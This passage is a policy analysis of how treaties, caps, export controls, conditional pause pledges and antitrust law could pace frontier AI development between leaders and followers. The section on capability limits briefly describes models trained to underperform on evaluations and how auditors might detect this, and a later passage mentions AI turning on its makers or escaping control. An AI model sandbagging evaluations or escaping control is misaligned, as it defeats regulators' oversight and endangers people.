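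Plan A doesn't try to preserve the American lead. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said the plan would "let other companies and countries catch up to the frontier". He wants to prevent a few companies or one government from controlling the most powerful AI. Alexander reports that Plan A expects China to agree partly because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie.

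That is also the obvious American objection, because if the agreement broke down after China had drawn level, the United States would have given up its lead and gained only time. The race might also be faster than before, because Kokotajlo expects the world to have ten or even a hundred times as much compute by then. He proposes destroying the data centres built since the agreement if it collapses. In the example, that would restore the leader's fivefold advantage in chips, which it could use to rebuild its lead, but the follower would keep any methods it had learned in the meantime.

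Going too slowly is also dangerous, because the agreement becomes more likely to fail the longer the limit holds, as New START did. A country could also use the missing 1.5% of chips for a secret project, which the authors calculate would need more than a decade to give it a decisive advantage. They put the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo thinks even that would leave roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

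### Lower limits for followers

Under tiered caps, the leader can train with up to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the follower with up to 10²⁶. Better algorithms help both equally, so the leader keeps five times as much effective compute. The follower's lag grows from seven months to almost 18, because it can no longer add compute and must reach the leader's present level through better algorithms alone.

This result depends on the leader and follower improving at the same speed. If copying and distillation let the follower's efficiency grow sixfold a year while the leader's grew threefold, the follower would draw level after 28 months despite its lower cap. But a follower on a low cap would gain less from methods that work best in large training runs, which Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* considers very important. If its efficiency doubled each year while the leader's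 tripled, the fivefold difference would grow to more than elevenfold in two years. To preserve a particular gap, the parties to a treaty would have to change the ratio regularly, and they would argue about it every time.

The United States briefly adopted a tiered cap on chips, though not on training. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, the 18 countries in the first tier kept unrestricted access to advanced chips, while those in the third, including China, faced an effective ban. All other countries were in the second tier and could import chips only up to various limits.

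Companies in the second tier could import more chips if they cut their supply-chain ties with China and met strict compliance standards, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*. The rule still annoyed allies. Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members, including Poland, were in the second tier, and the European Commission objected. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, so there is no evidence of how it would have affected the gap in capability.

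Export controls are a tiered cap that doesn't require the follower's agreement. IFP proposes tightening them. It estimates that the United States and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but that Chinese companies get enough computing power from abroad to reduce the advantage to about tenfold. They buy chips that Washington has approved for sale, smuggle others, order chips through front companies in third countries, and rent computing power from foreign cloud providers. The White House has claimed that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

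IFP thinks closing these routes and tightening controls on chip-making equipment could raise the advantage to well over a hundredfold. Combined with measures against distillation, this might in the best case extend the American lead to more than two years. In the example, if controls slowed the growth of the follower's compute from fivefold to twofold a year, the follower would need 28 months instead of 12 to reach a fixed cap.

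Better algorithms limit what such controls can achieve. IFP suggests that training may be becoming at least ten times as efficient each year. At a tenfold yearly gain, a follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute could match any given model two years after the leader built it, without adding chips. In an older projection, CNAS similarly expected hardware restrictions to leave a follower further and further behind the frontier, while the cost of training a model with any fixed capability fell about a thousandfold in five years.

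IFP proposes identifying the kinds of automated AI research that pose severe risks and setting a threshold for each, rather than a general cap. If companies crossed a threshold, the government would encourage them to move compute and staff into safety research, defences against misuse, or wider use of existing AI. IFP doesn't think the evidence justifies this yet and recommends only preparing for it.

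One of IFP's criteria is that policies should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries. A rule that bound only American companies could fail that test, while an international rule would need verification methods that hardly exist. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical ways to verify how others use AI chips. IFP recommends a public–private consortium to develop these tools and a pilot data centre whose workloads outsiders could verify. Until the tools are ready, a reliable international agreement might require large-scale inspections or closing data centres.

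Under IFP's approach, the United States would try to increase its lead while inviting China to write joint guidelines for managing the risks, which is a lot to ask of China. IFP, like Anthropic, expects a larger lead to help in talks. But a lead gives Washington leverage only if it is prepared to offer something in return, such as looser controls, and neither proposal specifies which controls Washington would give up.

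### Equal percentages with unequal results

In the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project separately proposed ways to pace American companies. Its main example limits shares of computing power rather than totals, with 70% for outside customers, 25% for published safety research and 5% for making models more capable.

A percentage cap works like a tiered cap without naming any tiers. Suppose the leader has 500,000 chips and the follower has 100,000. If a rule limits both to using 5 percent of their chips to improve their models, the leader may use 25,000 and the follower 5,000, so the leader keeps its fivefold advantage. The follower can still narrow the gap by buying more chips.

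The rule has very different effects if it covers only the leader. A follower that used half its chips to improve its models would have 50,000 for that work, twice as many as the leader. It could also read the results of the safety research the leader did on another 125,000 chips. The AI Futures Project assumes this research would advance capabilities about as much as an extra 5% of computing power. It would therefore start with a 5% minimum for published research and raise it only if the work mostly improved safety. Companies could keep some code secret, such as code that revealed a model's architecture.

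A company could get around the customer share, for example by having a friendly customer use its models to generate training data and then buying the data back. The AI Futures Project would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customers' data, and would have auditors check. Kokotajlo has also suggested a simpler split, with 80% of compute for customers and 20% for research and development.

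The effect of another option, the nine-month wait before companies may use a new model for AI research, also depends on which companies it covers. If it covered only American companies, a follower seven months behind could immediately use its newest model, which would be two months more advanced than the one the leader's researchers could use. The follower's researchers might do better still with the leader's newest public model, if they could get access to it. If the rule covered both countries, the follower's researchers would have to use models seven months less advanced than the leader's, as they do now.

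The AI Futures Project accepts that domestic rules can't last long. It estimates the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks that if the United States halted, China would take about a year to catch up because it would have less to copy. Domestic pacing could therefore gain at most about a year, whereas an international agreement could gain years or even decades. The group adds that slowing down while improving security could give the United States a larger lead later, because China might otherwise steal each new model soon after it is finished.

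### Limits on capability and risk

A limit on capability does not require predicting algorithmic progress. It holds the leader at its present level while the follower catches up, which takes seven months in the example. The leader would object to this, as it would to a falling cap. The follower might object more to the enforcement than to the limit, since foreign testers would need access to its best unreleased models.

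Measurement is the main technical difficulty. Regulators can count the chips for a training run before it starts, but they can test a model only once it exists, and by then the developer may have crossed the limit. A company could also train a model to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually detect this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and looking for a sudden improvement.

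A model's test results also depend on how much computing power it may use for each answer. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* examines two ways that spending more compute on inference, or running a model, could weaken a cap on training. Extra inference can make a finished model more capable, and it can produce high-quality data for training a better one. The evidence on the first effect suggests that it weakens training caps without making them useless. A limit on capability could cover both effects if testers let the model use plenty of compute.

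The AI Futures Project's preferred long-term option is a limit on risk. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work over the coming period would cause an existential catastrophe. The government would combine their estimates and could require each company to stay below, for example, 1% a month. If three companies each ran a 1% monthly risk, the total risk would reach 40% in about 17 months. The group admits this is an enormous risk by ordinary standards. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

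Under a limit on risk, the gap between companies would depend partly on how safe they were. Suppose the leader reaches the 1% limit at its present level of capability, and a more careless follower reaches it at 60% of the leader's effective compute. The follower would have to stop there until it improved its safety, while the leader could move ahead if it found better safeguards. Of the designs, only a risk limit gives the leader a legitimate way to keep its lead.

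The weakness is that the estimates depend on judgment. Companies would press assessors for lower figures, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. Rival countries such as the United States and China would find it even harder to agree, because they would have to trust the same assessors or at least accept each other's. Counting chips is a cruder method, but it leaves less room for dispute.

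### Limits on algorithm research

Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training, because otherwise the training limits would have to keep shrinking. Their draft bars anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored data centre. At half their top speed for low-precision arithmetic, the 16 chips would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴.

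If algorithms improved threefold a year, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after a year to keep the same control over capability. After two and a half years, even one chip would exceed the limit. Ordinary home computers would eventually become a concern, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor them. A single discovery could also make the limits too loose with little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer made training 7.2 times as efficient, which equals nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate.

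The draft relies on there being few people with the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. These measures seem easier to apply to large companies than to a few people testing ideas on a handful of chips. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and many scientists would surely resist it.

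A research ban's effect on the gap depends on the cap that goes with it. If the cap is at the frontier, the follower still catches up within a year by adding chips, while a cap far below existing models leaves the gap as it is. In both cases the leader keeps its unpublished methods secret unless inspectors or spies reveal them.

Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach to research. *total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls openness between the countries the plan's "beating heart". Each side would let the other see all its AI research, so neither could gain much by racing for a secret discovery. This openness would let a dangerously efficient algorithm spread around the world. It would also help a follower at once, because the follower would receive everything the leader had kept private. A leader that mainly wanted to protect its lead would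 therefore choose the ban, and a follower would choose transparency.

### The objection that tiers make inferiority permanent

Of the designs covered so far, tiered caps protect a lead most directly, but they are also the hardest for the trailing country to accept. China has in effect rejected them already. In October 2023 President Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which states that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or political system. Such declarations are easy to make, but this one would embarrass a Chinese leader who signed a treaty giving American companies a higher limit.

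The objection is weaker if China, like Japan in 1922, expects to do worse without a treaty. A ratio fixed at ten to one would be better for China than export controls that made it a hundred to one. But Chinese officials would have good reason to hide that expectation while they bargained.

Shared benefits could compensate followers for a lower limit, as in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The treaty recognises five nuclear powers, and all other members promise not to build nuclear weapons. In return, they get help with civilian nuclear energy and a promise that the five will negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Nearly every country has joined, but India refused because it considered the treaty discriminatory. Pakistan also stayed out, and both countries built nuclear weapons.

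China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 as one of the five recognised nuclear powers, so its membership doesn't show that it would accept a place in the lower tier. Most of the countries that gave up nuclear weapons had no realistic plan to build them or relied on an ally for protection. By analogy, access to American models might satisfy many countries with no frontier developer of their own, but probably not China. Followers would also worry that the leader could cut off their access in a dispute. Plan A partly addresses this by offering other countries data centres on their own territory and a share of the wealth from AI, as well as access to the models.

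Kokotajlo notes that a country's nuclear weapons are very unlikely to attack it, whereas he thinks advanced AI would more likely than not turn on its makers under current conditions. A follower that believed him would lose less by accepting a lower cap. It would also want a lower cap for the leader, since an American AI that escaped control would threaten China too.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals offers a different model, in which unequal limits become equal by a fixed date. With a few exceptions, rich countries had to phase out the main group of these chemicals, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), by 1996, while developing countries had until 2010. In 1990 the members also created a fund, financed by rich countries, to help the others switch to substitutes. China joined the protocol in 1991 and stopped most CFC production in 2007, ahead of its deadline.

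The Montreal Protocol is a poor precedent for protecting a lead because it gave poorer countries looser limits than richer ones. Its closest equivalent in AI would stop the leaders first and let followers continue until they reached the same level, as a fixed limit on capability does. The precedent is also weak because CFCs gave no country a military advantage, and companies in rich countries could profit from selling the substitutes.

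An AI treaty could still use fixed dates but reverse the order. Suppose the leader's cap stays at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP while the follower's rises from 10²⁶ to the same level over four years, by about 50% a year. At the old frontier pace, the leader would give up less than two months of its lead each year. It would have four years to work on safety, and the follower would know when its cap would match the leader's. The leader might accept this if it expected to lose its advantage anyway, and the follower might accept if it doubted it could catch up sooner on its own.

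The follower would have to believe that the leader would let the final increases happen. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a warning. Its members originally agreed to decide after 25 years whether to extend it, which gave the countries without nuclear weapons some influence over the five that had them. In 1995 they made it permanent, although the five still had their weapons. A follower would therefore be wise to insist on increases that take effect automatically unless both sides agree to stop them. The leader would probably want each increase to depend on its approval.

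## Commitments to pause only if others do

A leader that fears losing ground to a rival could promise to pause if the rival pauses too. Whether this works depends on what each leader would want to do once the other had stopped.

### Two leaders and two games

Suppose two leading companies, A and B, each decide whether to pause or race. In the tables, a higher number is better for the company, and A's result comes before B's. In a prisoner's dilemma, the results look like this:

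| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing, whatever B does. If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing, and if B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had paused.

An assurance game swaps the 3s and the 4s:

| | B pauses | B races |
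|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here each company likes a joint pause best, but pausing alone is still the worst result. With these numbers, A should pause only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to pause too.

A conditional promise ("I will pause if you do") solves the assurance game. If B refuses, A carries on and gets 1, as it would have anyway. If B accepts, both get 4 and neither gains by breaking its word. In a prisoner's dilemma, both companies could make the same promise, but either could then raise its result from 3 to 4 by secretly racing. The promise would need enforcement, such as a fine worth more than 1 or inspections that caught cheats quickly. Goldstein and Salib point out that inspectors would need to know about only the very best models.

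If the numbers are monthly results and the honest company resumes as soon as it notices cheating, a company gains from cheating in a 12-month pause only if inspections miss it for more than eight months. But a fixed end date weakens the promise. If detection takes two months, a company gains from cheating once fewer than three months remain, and a rival that expects this has a reason to cheat even earlier.

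Which game leaders are in depends partly on how risky they think racing is. In the illustrative model from *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a joint halt is worth 0 and racing after a rival has stopped is worth 1 − 10d, where d is the risk of disaster. Two evenly matched rivals therefore face a prisoner's dilemma if they put the risk below 10%, and an assurance game if they put it higher. If A put the risk at 15% and B put it at 5%, A would want to keep a mutual promise to halt, but B would want to break it.

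### A follower that signs nothing

If a follower, C, keeps training regardless of what A and B do, it gains on both leaders during a joint pause, so the pause is worth less than 4 to them. A leader that raced while the other paused would stay ahead of C, so it would still get 3.

| Each leader's loss from C's progress | Value of a joint pause | What the leaders face |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | 3 to 4 | An assurance game |
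| Between 1 and 3 | 1 to 3 | A prisoner's dilemma |
| More than 3 | Less than 1 | No reason to pause together |

C can therefore spoil an agreement between A and B long before it reaches the frontier. The loss is small at the start of a pause and grows as C catches up, so A and B might trust each other in the first month but no longer in the sixth. They could bring C into the agreement, or agree in advance to resume development when C comes too close.

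### Assurance contracts

An assurance contract is a pledge that binds its signatories only once enough others have signed. It works in four steps:

1. An organiser writes down what the signatories must do, how many must sign, and by when.
2. Parties sign, but owe nothing yet.
3. The organiser counts the signatures at the deadline.
4. If there are enough, the pledge binds everyone who signed. Otherwise it lapses.

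The fundraising website Kickstarter works this way. It charges backers only if a project reaches its target.

Suppose there are five AI developers. Each one that pauses loses 5 in business and lowers the risk of disaster by an amount worth 2 to every developer, including itself. A developer that paused alone would gain 2 and lose 5, so none would do it. If all five paused, each would gain 10 and lose 5, for a net gain of 5.

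Under a contract that needs all five developers' signatures, each developer gets a payoff of 5 if everyone signs and 0 otherwise. Signing can't leave a developer worse off, but one that expects the contract to fail has no reason to sign, and if all of them expect it to fail, it will.

In 1998, the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a solution called a dominant assurance contract. The organiser promises a bonus to those who sign if too few others do. With a bonus of 1, a developer that signs gets 5 if the others sign and 1 if they don't, both better than the 0 it gets by refusing. If everyone reasons this way, the contract succeeds and the organiser never pays the bonus. Tabarrok had in mind an entrepreneur who would profit from successful contracts. For a pause, a government or a foundation could guarantee the money, but the bonus would have to outweigh the drawbacks of signing for a company,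 including legal risk.

The bonus works less well if the contract needs only four signatures. A developer that expects the other four to sign gets 8 by staying out and 5 by joining. The bonus still rules out an outcome where nobody signs, but each developer may wait for the others to sign.

### Choosing the threshold

If each of the five developers has an independent 90% chance of signing, all five will sign 59% of the time, at least four 92% of the time, and at least three 99% of the time. But with only three signatures, each signatory gains 1 and each developer that doesn't sign gets 6. A low threshold is better if some developers have objections that no contract could overcome, while a high one is better if they are hoping to benefit from a pause without joining it, because it makes each signature essential.

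The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries, could not take effect until 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, which had produced 36% of those emissions, rejected the protocol in 2001. The protocol then could not take effect without Russia, which had produced 17%. Russia ratified it in 2004, after the European Union had backed its bid to join the World Trade Organization, and the protocol took effect the next year. The United States did not take part, and the protocol set no limits on China, whose emissions did not count towards the threshold.

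The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only when 44 named states with nuclear reactors have all ratified it. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed, the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed without ratifying, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even if each of the 44 had an independent 98% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify would be only 41%. The treaty has still influenced countries that it does not yet bind. From 1999 to 2025, only North Korea openly tested a nuclear weapon.

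A pause that needed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to sign would give each of them a veto and leave every follower free to continue. Requiring Moonshot and DeepSeek to sign as well would protect the leaders' position, but would also let either Chinese company hold out for concessions, as Russia did over the Kyoto Protocol. A threshold based on computing power could repeat Kyoto's mistake, because American companies, with a nine-to-one advantage over China, could meet a threshold of 85% of the two countries' combined computing power without a single Chinese signature.

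The signatories could also make the length of the pause depend on how many developers join. For example, they could pause for one month if only the three leaders sign and for a year if the main Chinese developers do too.

### "I will if you will"

In 2015, David MacKay, Peter Cramton and two other researchers proposed a related idea for climate policy in *Price carbon — I will if you will*. They wanted countries to negotiate a common carbon price instead of each choosing its own target.

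A simple game shows why this helps. Ten players have $10 each, and an organiser doubles any money they put in a pot and shares it equally among them. A player gets back only 20 cents of each dollar they contribute, so a selfish player contributes nothing. If instead each player names an amount and everyone has to contribute the lowest amount named, raising that amount by $1 costs each player $1 and returns $2, so everyone should name $10.

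Leading AI developers could each name the longest joint pause they would accept, and all would then pause for the shortest time named. A company that named six months would not risk pausing for six months while a rival paused for two. But the least willing company would set the length for everyone, and the agreement would not bind trailing developers that didn't take part.

### The parts of a reciprocity trigger

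A reciprocity trigger starts, relaxes or ends a commitment depending on what others do. Anyone drafting one has to decide what to measure, who measures it, what level sets off the trigger, how long to wait, and what happens next.

A commitment can be nearly worthless if it restricts the wrong activity. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because its other research continues, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. He expects that if Anthropic always waited 14 days before using a new model for capability research, full automation of AI research would be delayed by about two weeks. Companies that promised to match one another's pretraining delays could therefore all keep their promises but barely slow down.

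According to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its base models has improved and asked other developers to do the same. A trigger could use these figures, but they leave out improvements from post-training and don't cover companies that decline to publish.

Companies also need an evaluator they can all trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider saw the original start date for Anthropic's next training run or will see when it begins. Embedded evaluators could check such dates, but Karpf doubts they would stay independent. Entry-level jobs at Anthropic are advertised at around $400,000, so evaluators who earned much less might hope to be hired by the company they were checking. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. He argues that bank supervisors work better because the government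 requires them and can impose large fines.

### A pause that ends when a follower gets close

Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agree on a joint pause that lapses when any non-member comes within three months of the frontier, and the nearest non-member starts seven months behind. That gap is consistent with Amodei's remark, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

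The members could define "within three months" as a fixed score. If the frontier stood at 160 on the ECI when the pause began and had been rising by about a point a month, they could set the trigger at 157. Measuring the gap by how long ago the frontier was at the follower's level would not work, because a follower that started seven months behind and improved at the frontier's old pace would remain seven months behind by that measure until it drew level.

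They also need time to respond. Suppose they take a month to confirm the result and three months to train their next models.

| | Follower keeps the old frontier pace | Follower moves at half that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger reached | After 4 months | After 8 months |
| Gap when the members confirm it | 2 months | 2.5 months |
| Gap just before their new models are ready | Follower 1 month ahead | 1 month |

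At the old pace, a three-month trigger would come too late. The leaders would need to set it at four months to avoid being overtaken, and it would then go off after only three months of pausing. Faster confirmation would let them pause for longer without extra risk.

False alarms are more likely when there are many followers. Suppose test scores have a standard error of one point, equivalent to one month. A follower that was actually five months behind would appear to cross the three-month line about 2% of the time. With six such followers, the chance of at least one false alarm in a round of tests would be 13%. A second, independent test of any model that crossed the line would cut this to about 0.3%. The second test should use private questions, because a model tuned to a public benchmark could also pass a second test of the same kind.

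Members that want to resume have an incentive to make the gap look small. They could choose tests that suit the follower, accept the follower's own claims, or understate how good their best internal model is. They could also narrow the actual gap by publishing useful research or making their models easier to distil.

A follower that wants the leaders to stay paused has an incentive to hide its progress. It could release weaker models and keep its best one in-house until it had passed the frontier. Chinese developers now tend to release models quickly, but a commitment to end the pause when others catch up would give them a reason to hold them back.

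How members respond to the trigger also affects these incentives. If the whole agreement lapses, one false alarm can restart the race. Members could instead resume only as fast as the follower is moving, which would hold the gap steady and give a member hoping to race much less to gain from setting off the trigger.

### Clauses in company policies

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has included a reciprocity clause since April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment, and to check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when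 it appeared. In 2026, OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach.

The clause is a vague trigger because OpenAI decides whether a rival's safeguards are comparable and how far to relax its own. It also lets OpenAI loosen its requirements in response to a careless rival, with no provision for tightening them if a rival is more careful. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 has a similar weakness. It states that Google's adoption of the safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

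OpenAI's 2018 charter has a different trigger. The company promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The charter's example of a typical condition was a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This makes a rival's progress a reason to stop, and a company that trusted its rival enough to honor the promise would not fear being overtaken.

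### Matching a rival and promising to follow

Altman's promise to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators shows how reciprocity can work without a contract. Anthropic moved first, without making its commitment conditional on others. Amodei says evaluators have since begun work there. But Zvi notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators fully employee-like access, partly to protect company intellectual property. Matching Anthropic was also fairly easy, since evaluators do not slow training by themselves.

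Several leaders have said they would slow down if everyone else did. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. Anthropic's June pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches called it "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. If sincere, such statements are still useful because they suggest the leaders are in an assurance game. Signing a contract with a threshold that others could realistically meet would be a much better test of sincerity.

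Zvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. Amodei has three reasons for opposing a pause: his fear of authoritarian states, the benefits of AI, and his belief that companies can build it safely. The last two would still apply if everyone stopped, so a conditional pledge might not persuade him. He does say that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible, and he doesn't make that promise conditional on what rivals do.

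### Coordinated pausing and China's response

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. A developer whose model failed would pause some of its research and development, and the others would pause related work when they learned of the failure. They would analyse the danger, add safeguards, and resume only when they met agreed safety standards.

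Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a scheme for developers to pause together. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement, hire the same auditor and promise to act on its findings, or follow a legal requirement. A company that found and reported a problem would then not be the only one to lose out. But each developer could avoid triggering a pause by testing less thoroughly, so the version with a shared auditor seems more reliable than voluntary pausing. None of the versions would stop a developer outside the scheme from catching up.

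The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States could tighten its limits on risk if China adopted similar rules and relax them if China accelerated. This gives Beijing a reason to cooperate, but the proposal leaves open how to measure a Chinese acceleration. American companies would have an interest in reporting one because it could loosen the limits on them.

The group suggests a voluntary version for companies, in which they agree on a level of risk that independent assessors would measure. Each company could then take a small step and wait for the others to match it. The group calls this very fragile, because the race could resume if one company broke away.

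Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, recommends a bolder approach to China. The United States would pause AI research and development first, partly to show that it was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, and it would then move as slowly as it could without losing. The group expects China to need about a year to catch up, so a two-month pause would use up about a sixth of that lead. Beijing could prolong the talks to close more of the gap, which is a good reason to set a deadline.

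### Antitrust law

A conditional pledge between rivals may be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, courts treat some agreements as illegal whatever their effects. These include price fixing and agreements whose only purpose is to limit output. Courts judge others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. The firm thinks safety arguments are unlikely to save a pause that a court puts in the first category.

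Making a pledge to pause conditional on rivals pausing too makes it attractive but also legally risky, because the pledge then offers competitors an agreement. A company that slows down on its own has made no such agreement. Holland & Knight notes that a court would look more kindly on companies that invested jointly in safety research and chose their development timelines independently, but that arrangement would not assure any company that its rivals would slow down.

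Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI development. Scripps News reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) that the alleged victims include paying subscribers. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' public replies as acceptance. The complaint also quotes Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption as evidence of intent. It contains no internal documents, and public support for a general idea is weak evidence of a specific agreement. Even so, the lawsuit gives companies a reason to avoid signing anything more definite.

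Experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the authorities. A company could, for instance, ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department expects to challenge a plan. One expert doubted that the authorities could balance safety against lost competition at all, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

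David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, takes a more favourable view. He argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and competition, and that the law protects restrictions that support a legitimate joint project, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. The lawyer Evan Miller also believes that companies have more room to cooperate on safety than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, 2026).

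In Europe, carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion for that agreement. AI companies that agreed on minimum safety standards would face less legal risk than companies that also promised not to exceed them.

### The accusation that a pause is a cartel

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the request for an antitrust exemption a pretext for building a cartel. The Trump administration described the request as "moat-digging", according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). Opponents of corporate power also criticized it, including Hanley and Rao, who call it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

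The American Conservative argues that leaders could use a slowdown to cut their spending on training without fear that more ambitious rivals would overtake them. It compares Amodei's embedded evaluators to the published prices that American railway companies once lobbied for, which helped them catch any company that secretly undercut the others. The comparison has some force because a joint pause and a price cartel both need a way to detect cheating. But evaluators would check training rather than prices, and they could report breaches to a public authority without showing companies one another's plans.

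Followers are also a problem for the cartel theory. A cartel profits by keeping cheaper substitutes away from its customers, but a pause that left out Moonshot and DeepSeek would let their models catch up while the leaders' products stopped improving. The leaders would save on training but lose much of the premium they charge. The accusation would be more plausible if they also sought a ban on open-weight models or rules that only large companies could afford. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Sacks makes the second complaint, saying that big companies can absorb fixed compliance costs that makers of small custom models cannot. Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially open-weight ones.

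A law would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because Congress would set the limit instead of the companies. Amodei favours a law, but Congress had not passed one eleven weeks after his first essay. Because an American law could not bind foreign followers, it would need its own condition for lifting the limit, and a regulator would have to decide when a foreign model had come too close.
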